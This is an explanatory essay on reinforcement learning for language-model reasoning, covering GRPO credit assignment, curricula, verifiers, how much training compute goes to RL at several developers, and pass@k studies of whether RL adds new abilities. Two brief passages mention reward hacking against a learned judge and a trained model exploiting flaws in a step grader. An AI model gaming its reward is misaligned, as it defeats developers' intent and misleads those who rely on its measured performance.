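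R1-Zero trained on each question about 1.6 times on average, with 16 rollouts each time, for a total of roughly 26 rollouts per question. If its success rate on a problem stayed at one in 10,000, it would have had about one chance in 400 of solving that problem during training. But the success rate can rise if what the model learns on other problems carries over. A method learned on easier problems may make success on a harder one frequent enough to reinforce.

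Curricula use this effect by choosing problems near the edge of the model's ability. According to Lambert, many developers have the model attempt each problem several times before training and keep the problems it solves about 20% to 80% of the time. Some also set problems aside during the run and bring the harder ones back later, or discard groups in which every rollout received the same score and refill the batch. Verma warns that without such measures, the reward curve flattens as more problems become too easy, and a developer can wrongly conclude that the model has finished learning.

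Developers can also create harder problems as needed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model that began to solve most of its training tasks, so the company selected and wrote harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program with many tests, and the model has to rebuild the feature so that the tests pass. The title of *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) suggests that a model can also keep learning from nearly solved problems if it starts partway through one of its rare failed attempts.

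Partial credit helps when every rollout fails. Suppose seven programs each pass three of ten tests and an eighth passes five. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, all eight advantages are zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the average is 0.325, and the better program has an advantage of +0.175. The model can then improve at a task it has never completed. But passing five tests may not be a step toward passing ten, because a program that returns the expected output for five particular inputs gets the same credit as one that is half finished.

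Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, changed the advantage instead of the reward. They gave every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other rollouts in its group. When a whole group fails, training then lowers the probability of all its attempts, which makes other outputs more likely. In groups of four, a model trained this way reached 73.8% on a test of school-level word problems, compared with 28.4% for a version of GRPO. The gap probably overstates the benefit, since a smaller model in *DeepSeekMath* reached 88.2% on the same test using ordinary GRPO. A group of failures also gives the model no example of what to try instead, and when there are countless wrong approaches, steering it away from four of them hardly helps.

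RL can reduce the range of approaches a model tries, because raising the probability of those that already work makes its rollouts more alike. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which this loss of variety accompanied most of the gain in performance and made models worse on unfamiliar questions. They also describe a theory that divides training into two stages. In the first, rewards go mainly to good tokens that the model already tends to choose. In the second, which comes only after long exploration, the best tokens gain probability even if they started out rare. If developers stop during the first stage, they may get a more reliable model that has missed the best reasoning available to it. Separate experiments are needed to test whether base models already contain the solutions that RL brings out.

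### Credit spread over thousands of tokens

In ordinary GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A rollout of 20,000 tokens might contain a brilliant step, a mistake and its correction. If the answer is right, the update makes all three more likely.

Averaging over many rollouts removes much of this error. A step that makes no difference appears about as often in successes as in failures, so its increases and decreases roughly cancel. A useful step appears more often in successes, but detecting this can take many attempts. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 800 rollouts with the step and 800 without it, or 100 groups of 16 in total. This evidence can accumulate across different problems if the step is a general habit, such as checking a result by substituting it back into the equation. That would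 help explain why RL strengthens such habits, and why ideas useful on only one problem are harder to learn.

Before GRPO, developers often used an algorithm that trained a second model to predict the final reward from a partial response. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this is difficult with long chains of thought because the model writing the response may later retract what it has written. Another approach, used in *DeepSeekMath*, is to have a reward model grade each step. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized grades for its step and all later steps, so a wrong step could lose credit even if the final answer was correct.

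DeepSeek later gave up on step grading for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that it is hard to say what counts as one step, and harder to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. The trained model can also exploit flaws in the model that grades its steps. Step grading could hinder superhuman reasoning too, because a grader that has learned what good steps look like may mark down an unfamiliar step that would have led to the right answer.

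Cursor's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For each such mistake, Cursor writes a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and inserts it just before the model acts. With the hint, the model gives a higher probability to a valid tool. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint, at that point only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout.

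Lambert describes a related method from Xiaomi, which trained a specialist model for each subject and then had one student model learn from all of them token by token. The student matched its strongest teacher in each subject and needed fewer samples than it would when trained on a single score at the end. Both methods need a person or model that knows what the better behavior would have been. They should therefore make training more efficient up to the level of the hints or the teachers, but any improvement beyond that level would have to come from rewarding the result.

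### What a verifier can check

DeepSeek's choice of training problems shows how much the training depends on the verifier. The company left proofs out of its mathematics questions because they are hard to check. It included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, which are easy to score but can be answered correctly by guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options gets two of eight rollouts right on average, and those two receive the same +1.73 as they would if their reasoning were sound. Lucky guesses are much rarer on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

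Slow checking also limits this training. DeepSeek wrote that long evaluation times kept it from using RL widely on software engineering, and that R1 improved little over its predecessor there. It used models to judge some answers against a reference, which worked well for a phrase or a sentence but less well for long writing, where people disagree about what is correct. For tasks with no reliable reward signal, it relied on human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of RL. Longer training against a learned judge tends to produce reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

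A verifier does not need the answer in advance. Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, so a model could earn a reward for factoring a number that nobody has factored. Pretraining on Yudkowsky's list of primes and products also favors a model that can factor, but only on numbers whose factors someone has already written down. With reinforcement learning, however, a model that does not already have a good method for factoring a 300-digit product will fail on every rollout, and the update will be zero. A curriculum of gradually longer numbers would help only if the methods that worked on the short ones kept working on the long ones.

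Formal proof avoids some of these problems, because a proof checker tests every step of a proof written in its language. Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They argue that AI systems should learn mostly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measured effects in the world, which for a tutoring system might be a student's exam results. Such rewards, they argue, can reinforce good ideas that an expert scoring a plan in advance might not recognize.

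This would extend RL to many tasks that no program can check today, but it would also make credit harder to assign. An exam result may arrive months after the lessons, and it depends on the student, the school and the exam as well as on the tutor. A proof checker returns a result much sooner and without that noise.

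## How much of the compute and the information in training now comes from reinforcement learning?

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes a code editor and the Composer models that work inside it, has disclosed more than most. It reports that most of the compute behind its recent models was used after the original pretraining. Most of the information still comes from pretraining, because in reinforcement learning a rollout of thousands of tokens receives only one reward.

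### Cursor's disclosures

For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, Cursor scaled up RL by a factor of 20 and kept the same pretrained model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If the factor of 20 applies to compute, and nearly all the post-training was RL, then RL for Composer 1 used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps not much more. Cursor did not name the base model or give the amount of compute for either stage. If the base model was small, post-training could have exceeded pretraining without using much compute.

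Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 came from the base (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the share from "additional training and RL" was 85%, according to Cursor's product page. Since both models have the same base, Cursor's own training grew from about three times Moonshot's compute to nearly six times.

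The 85% includes continued pretraining as well as RL. In continued pretraining, Cursor trains the base model on more text, mostly code, using the ordinary next-token loss. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage for the earlier model. Most of the stage's compute went to sequences of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning before RL began. RL's share is below 85%, but outsiders can't tell how far below because Cursor gives a single figure for everything it added to Composer 2.5.

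Cursor also tested how continued pretraining affects RL. Its researchers gave three copies of a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pretraining, then fine-tuned each on the same small dataset and put each through an identical RL run. The copies that were better at predicting code earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Sasha Rush describes better base knowledge as "reliably translating into a better agent". "Reliably" is a strong word for a test on three copies of one model, but the result agrees with DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's experience that RL works better on a better base.

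This makes it hard to infer how much each stage contributed from its share of compute. If better prediction makes every RL step more productive, some of the gain that appears during RL depends on both stages and can't be assigned to either one. Cursor says it returned to prediction after the 20-fold increase in RL, adding continued pretraining for Composer 2. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, using ten times the total compute. Cursor may also have wanted its own base model for commercial reasons, since users had criticized it for not mentioning that Composer 2 came from Kimi.

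### Estimates for the largest developers

Cursor is unusual because another company pretrained its base model. At a developer that pretrains its own flagship model, RL would have to use much more compute to exceed pretraining.

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications the chips perform. *How far can reasoning models scale*, by the research institute Epoch AI, collects what developers had revealed about training compute by May 2025. For DeepSeek-R1, it cites an estimate by Ege Erdil that RL generated about 2 trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20% of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

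DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero implies a much lower figure. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have totaled only about 210 billion tokens even if every one had reached the length limit, which DeepSeek doubled late in the run. At the compute per token in Erdil's estimate, that is about 2% of the pretraining compute. This calculation leaves out R1's further RL, but that RL would have needed more than eight times R1-Zero's maximum number of tokens to bring the total to 2 trillion.

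Two other models used even less RL compute relative to the pretraining of their base models, under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both did well on benchmarks, but before the RL, Nvidia had fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Some of the RL that shaped the two models was therefore done in training R1 and o3-mini, and these percentages don't include it.

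OpenAI says that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks this refers to RL alone. OpenAI's chart shows an early version of o1 scoring around 25% on the AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if the chart counted pretraining. But the chart gives only ratios, so the share of training compute that went to RL isn't known for either model. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it could catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

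Two months later, xAI released Grok 4. The company says in *Grok 4* (2025) that it ran RL on its 200,000-GPU cluster "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of its earlier efforts. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, gives the figure as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. If "pretraining scale" means as much compute as pretraining, RL took half of Grok 4's training compute. It could also mean a similar number of chips running for less time, or compute of the same order of magnitude. Epoch AI calls xAI's public statements about Grok 4's training "often vague" and considers its own estimates significantly uncertain.

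GPT-5 probably also had a larger share of RL than OpenAI's earlier models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI focused on post-training because it brought better returns, but could not yet scale it to the compute of GPT-4.5. A model can therefore improve on its predecessor with less total training compute, and RL can become more important without taking most of the budget. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the stronger claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months.

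For Google, by contrast, the analysts estimate that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5% as much compute as pretraining, and they think Google's spending on post-training was still small for Gemini 3. They put the Chinese developer Qwen at around 5%. They haven't published a method for these estimates, but if the Gemini 2.5 Pro figure is even roughly right, Google built a competitive reasoning model with over 90% of its training compute in pretraining.

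The exact RL shares of o1, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are therefore unknown, and none of these estimates covers a flagship model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that sparse data also weakens Ord's related argument that extra RL compute brings poor returns.

### Operations, chip time and experiments

Even with full disclosure, RL's share would depend on whether compute is measured in operations or dollars. Chips rarely run at full speed, and they fall especially far short of it when generating rollouts. To convert operations into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed and RL only 5–20%, though their appendix gives a range of 1–10% for RL.

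Suppose RL performs a fifth of the operations in a training run. If pretraining runs at 25% of full speed and RL at 10%, RL takes 38% of the chip time, and so 38% of the cost. If RL instead runs at 3%, it takes 68%. RL could therefore be either the smaller expense or the main one, depending on how efficiently it uses the chips.

Most spending on research compute also happens outside the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. If much of it went to testing which RL tasks and rewards work, RL's share of the development cost could be much larger than its share of the final run.

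Training that uses little compute can have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 did far better than GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions without much more training compute. Reinforcement learning might produce most of a model's recent gains with 1% of the training compute, or only small improvements with 85%.

### Thirty thousand bits against one

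Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates the most a model could learn from each token it processes. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and a well-trained model that uses the preceding text needs about 3.

Ord checks the last figure against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10¹² weights and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text. The weights can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token. He is surprised at how closely the figures match, but the match shows only that GPT-4 had room for that much information, not how much it stored.

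Since a pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit however long the rollout, the comparison depends on length. DeepSeek's first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a low figure for long reasoning:

10,000 tokens of text: 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 bits

one rollout of 10,000 tokens: at most 1 bit

For long programming tasks, Ord guesses that a rollout takes about a million tokens. He bases this on tests by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The tests allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the tokens it read. A million tokens of text would carry 3 million bits of information, while the rollout would still provide at most one bit.

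The limit of 1 bit applies only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the verdict is

*H*(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

For a task that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, this is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits per rollout. Most of it comes from the rare success, which carries about 10 bits. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the developer has to generate 10 million tokens to get about 11 bits. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model fails once in 1,000 tries yields the same amount. Ord notes that this makes it expensive to train a model from good to very reliable.

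Leaving aside the reward for format, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts delivered at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens supplied about 44 trillion bits, eight million times as much. Yet reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME accuracy about fivefold. A small amount of the right information may be enough to produce a large improvement, the base model may already have had most of what it needed, or both.

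### Objections to the count

Much of the 3 bits per token may be uncertainty that no amount of learning can remove. For Kimi-K2-Base, the extrapolated minimum loss was only about 7% below the model's actual loss. If that is right, a strong model near the end of pretraining could gain only about 0.2 bits per token that would help it with other text, or about 2,000 bits from 10,000 tokens. This would reduce pretraining's advantage in Ord's comparison by a factor of 15, but pretraining would still provide far more information per token than reinforcement learning.

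Rewards can also carry more than one bit. A reward equal to the share of ten tests passed has eleven possible values, so it can carry up to about 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Cursor rewards Composer 2 for correct, brief code that follows good engineering practice, and penalizes long rollouts. Some of this extra information concerns style and speed. Even if a reward carried 32 bits, text would still carry almost 1,000 times as much information. Cursor's textual hints carry more than its rewards do, but that information comes from whoever wrote them.

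A deeper objection is that the count of bits per rollout covers only information from outside the system. A system can also learn from its own computation, as AlphaGo Zero did from its own search and as a mathematician does when proving a theorem without new data. A low count therefore can't show that RL will stop short of superhuman ability.

Ord acknowledges that DeepMind's Go and Atari programs soon became far better than people. He reconciles this with his figures by suggesting that RL teaches a narrow task in great depth but gives little breadth. DeepMind found that training a program on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, which is why people kept discovering unexpected abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ord hypothesizes that there will be fewer such surprises as developers shift toward RL.

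Developers have responded by training on a wider range of tasks. xAI says it expanded its verifiable training data from mainly mathematics and code to many more subjects. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell RL environments (simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks), including copies of websites at about $20,000 each. If RL on one subject improved reasoning in all the others, developers would have less reason to pay for this variety, although they may also want models that know how to use particular software.

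### Counting only what concerns reasoning

RL can account for most of the compute spent on reasoning long before it accounts for most of the total, because developers choose the tasks for RL, while pretraining covers every subject in its text. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the pretraining text consists of mathematics, code and other careful reasoning, and that all of the RL goes to tasks of that kind. RL would then account for more than half of the compute spent on reasoning once it exceeded about 9% of the total. Grok 4 almost certainly passed that point, if xAI's statement is even roughly true, and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did not. However, much of RL's compute goes to generating rollouts rather than updating weights.

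RL would need a much bigger advantage to match pretraining on information. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens and 3 bits per token of text, the two supply equal information about reasoning only if one bit of text in 30,000 concerns reasoning. With rollouts of a million tokens, the fraction falls to one in 3 million. At the smaller figure of 0.2 bits per token, the first fraction rises to one in 2,000. Textbooks, proofs, programs and arguments surely make up more of the training text than that. Pretraining therefore almost certainly still supplies most of the information for reasoning at the level of the people who wrote the text, though the exact number of bits is debatable.

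Only a small part of the information in text creates pressure toward superhuman inference. Assume, as before, that reasoning better than any author's helps predict one token in 100,000, and that it saves 10 nats, or about 14 bits, on each of these tokens. Then 10,000 tokens of text carry about 1.4 bits of pressure toward superhuman inference, roughly the same as the 1-bit limit for one rollout. If such tokens are ten times rarer, 10,000 tokens of text carry less than that limit, but a million tokens would still carry 14 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a million-token rollout.

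The bit of information from a rollout adds pressure toward superhuman inference only if the task requires a conclusion that no human author could have drawn, and DeepSeek's mathematics questions came with known answers. To settle the comparison between RL and pretraining, we would need to know how many RL tasks and how many tokens of text go beyond what people can do, and nobody has measured either.

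## Can models trained this way solve problems that their base models cannot?

RL raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME about fivefold with very little outside information. According to the sharpening hypothesis, this was possible because the base model could already solve many of those problems occasionally. If the hypothesis is right, RL makes models more reliable, but the range of problems they can solve still comes from pretraining.

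### Why researchers compare models over many attempts

To test this, researchers compare the base model with its RL version on pass@k (at least one success in *k* attempts), averaged over many problems. Ordinary accuracy scores aren't enough, because a rise from 0% to 60% on a problem looks almost the same as a rise from 2% to 60%. If RL taught the model new solutions, the RL version should stay ahead however large *k* becomes, but the base model should catch up if RL only made solutions it could already produce more likely.

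The measure comes from code generation, where a test suite can pick out the one program in a batch that works. Researchers draw *n* rollouts per problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rollouts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If 2 of 128 rollouts succeed, pass@1 is 1.6%, but pass@64 is 75%.

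Pass@k suits a test of whether a model can solve a problem at all, because it counts a correct answer that appears only twice in 128 rollouts. A majority vote would be closer to how people use models, but that answer would lose the vote.

### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their main mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and went straight from pretraining to RL, with a reward only for correct answers. The RL versions were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them when allowed tens to hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128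 attempts per problem.

They also found that the base version of a 7-billion-parameter model could solve 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The RL version could solve 19, all of which the base version could also solve. In a sample of programming problems, the RL version solved only one that its starting model did not.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 others and on 500 problems from a second collection. The results for GRPO show how the two measures moved apart as training continued:

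| | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps of RL, accuracy on the Omni-MATH test had almost tripled, but judging by pass@256, the model could solve about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model could. RL may have made some new problems solvable and lost more than 43 others.

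Yue and colleagues' tables only partly support their claim that base models consistently surpass RL models at large *k*. At *k* = 256, all six RL algorithms in this experiment beat the base model on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, and three of the six beat it on the Omni-MATH test. These gains are too small to show that RL taught the model much, but they suggest that a short RL run leaves the range of problems a model can solve roughly unchanged, and that the losses come with longer training.

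Part of the loss comes from less varied output. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are) until its output was as varied as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems at large *k* but still fewer than the base model. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little. They think RL depends on the base model's existing tendencies, since random text would almost never earn a reward, but is also confined by them, because a rollout that departs far from them is usually nonsense and gets marked wrong.

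Mathematics and code may be the easiest subjects for sharpening, because the pretraining text contains so much of both. Tasks that require using tools over several turns are much rarer there, so we might expect RL to add more. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 pairs of open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, each pair a base model and its finished version. The three benchmarks involved calling software functions, shopping on a simulated website, and a mixture of tool-use tasks. Since a base model has no built-in format for calling tools, Oh and colleagues wrapped it in a light harness, a program that describes the tools in the prompt and converts the model's text into tool calls.

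The base models usually caught up here too. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the base version of Google's Gemma-4-31B solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and the finished version solved 56%. Post-training did make the model more reliable on some tasks. The finished version solved 26% of all tasks on every attempt, while the base version solved none on every attempt.

On WebShop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B overtook its finished version after about 3 attempts, while the base version of the smallest Gemma 4 model had still not overtaken its finished version after 128. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models store more ways of solving a task and so can lose more of them.

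They summarize the effect with the Sharpening Tax, which measures how much less a finished model gains from repeated attempts than its base model. At a budget of 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. A positive tax doesn't always mean that the finished model solves fewer tasks. Suppose a base model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, and post-training raises the 20% to 100%. Both models can solve the same tasks, but the tax is positive because the finished model no longer gains from retrying. The 36 cases therefore include models that solve tasks in fewer attempts as well as models that lost solutions.

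The comparison is also limited as evidence about RL on reasoning, because Oh and colleagues switched off thinking mode, the long chain of thought that many finished models write before acting. Their budget counted rollouts, and thinking would have given the finished models extra computation in each one. Switching it off was fair to the base models, but using a long chain of thought well is a large part of what RL on reasoning teaches. When they switched thinking on for two models on one benchmark, the finished models improved, but the base models still caught up at large *k*.

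The second limit is that the developers haven't fully disclosed how they trained these models. The finished versions may combine fine-tuning, preference training and RL in any proportion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL. Oh and colleagues ran their own RL on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary post-training, using two puzzle games. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes to targets, GRPO raised accuracy from 20.7% to 36.5% but lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.3%. When they raised the sampling temperature during training on puzzles the model kept failing, pass@128 fell only to 72.5%, and accuracy was slightly higher than in the first run. Much of the drop in pass@128 therefore came from how they ran RL.

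Lambert calls the broader view behind these results the elicitation theory of post-training. According to this theory, the base model sets most of the finished model's potential and post-training draws it out. Oh and colleagues note that Lambert has also said the theory may fit light post-training better than compute-heavy RL.

A study of what changes inside the model supports the same conclusion. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on activity from a 1.5-billion-parameter model before, during and after RL, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. RL mostly strengthened features for layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around mathematical expressions. When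 they added those features directly to the pre-RL model's activity, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL model. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less.

They then took a different 1.5-billion-parameter model and picked out 29 school-level word problems that it got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But they had picked problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled instead, it solved them 23.5% of the time on the first attempt. The result therefore shows that RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and is little evidence of whether RL can teach it to solve new ones.

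### The evidence that RL can add solutions

Liu, Diao and colleagues report in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL does expand the range of problems a model can solve. That seems to conflict with the steady decline in the table above, but that run lasted only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with RL on a larger scale would eventually overtake its base model.

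Du and colleagues also found that longer training changed the result. After accuracy seemed to have stopped improving, they restarted RL for another 2,000 steps, and the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They didn't check whether the original model could have solved the additional problems with more attempts.

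The starting point may matter as well as the length. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and ran RL on each copy. In a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on school-level word problems from about 2% to about 18%, and also substantially raised pass@8 and pass@32. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before RL, they saw the familiar pattern, in which RL raised accuracy but lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning, rather than RL, restricts what the model explores.

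Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no fine-tuning before RL and still fell behind. Bansal and colleagues stopped at *k* = 32, and in the earlier study many of the base models overtook their RL versions only at larger values of *k*. The early copies were also unstable. Some runs from them failed to improve at all, and the reported results exclude those runs.

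The experiment shows that RL can widen the range of problems a weak model can solve, at least within 32 attempts. On harder mathematics, RL on the saved copies worked less well. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining raised the gain from RL much more than making the model four times larger did. The copies with the highest pass@k before RL also tended to have the highest pass@k afterwards. So even where RL adds solutions, what it can add depends on the model's pretraining data.

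Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to push models past their limits deliberately. They started from the problem that a group of failed rollouts teaches GRPO nothing. For each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they:

1. sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find which ones the model solved rarely or not at all;
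2. fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from a teacher model for about 20 problems near that limit;
3. ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

On average across three repetitions, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. In 226 of the 538 cases where a base model had failed a test problem 256 times, the trained model could solve it.

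The trained models also failed some problems that their base models could solve. The total number of failures fell from 538 to 350, a drop of only 188, so there must have been 38 such problems. The counts also don't match the percentages the paper reports for three of the five models. For one of them, the percentages imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper counts 86. The starting counts do match for the other two models, which learned to solve 129 of the 331 problems they had failed before training.

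The base models' accuracy was also low. Cai and colleagues report 17.7% on MATH500 for the same 7-billion-parameter model that scored 34.5% in the study by Yue and colleagues. If Cai and colleagues' prompts or length limits held the base models back, some of the improvement could come from handling the test format better, although this should affect pass@256 less than accuracy.

The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods, so even at face value, the result doesn't show that RL alone expands what a model can do. Yue and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's written reasoning. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every *k* they tested. By copying an RL-trained teacher, a student can therefore gain abilities that it might not have gained from RL itself, but this doesn't explain where the teacher got them.

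### Lucky answers

A single random guess at an AIME answer is unlikely to be right, but many guesses may include the right one. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 64% chance of hitting each answer in that many attempts. On 30 problems, it would hit about 19 answers, as many as the RL model in their comparison.

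Real models don't guess evenly, but the base model can still get more answers right by luck. Its answers vary more, so over hundreds of attempts it has more chances to hit the right number by accident than an RL model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Some of the fall in pass@256 after RL could therefore be a loss of lucky guesses rather than of real solutions.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 word problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. On the AIME, they removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of the 6 hardest remaining problems they could judge, the base model had a sound solution to 5 and the RL model to 4. So the base model could solve most of these problems by reasoning, though six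 AIME problems is a small sample.

Judging a solution is also hard. One of the responses that Yue and colleagues print as correct, chosen from 2,048 attempts, answers a problem that asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model sets up the right equation, but writes 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024, and 805 for one that should be 905. The two mistakes cancel when it subtracts, so it still gets the correct answer, 73.

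Programming is a better test because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible, and base models overtook RL models there too. WebShop, the shopping benchmark, is somewhere in between. Oh and colleagues chose tasks in which a flawed attempt can't earn credit from a lucky final answer, but WebShop counts any purchase that fully matches the request. A model that searches sensibly and then picks almost at random from the results should sometimes buy the right product in 128 attempts.

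### A solution in a million

A deeper difficulty is deciding when a base model "has" a solution. With enough attempts, random typing would produce a correct proof of any provable theorem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that their base models found correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. But then whether training counts as sharpening an existing ability or teaching a new one depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

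Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and RL raises that to one in two. The base model would need about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 30 billion tokens. Without a verifier, someone would also have to find the one correct answer among the 3 million. The base model can produce the solution, but nobody could use it. At *k* = 1,024, the base model would have a 0.1% chance of solving the problem, so the change would be counted as a new ability under pass@k. Someone who looked only at whether the base model could ever produce the answer would call the same change sharpening.

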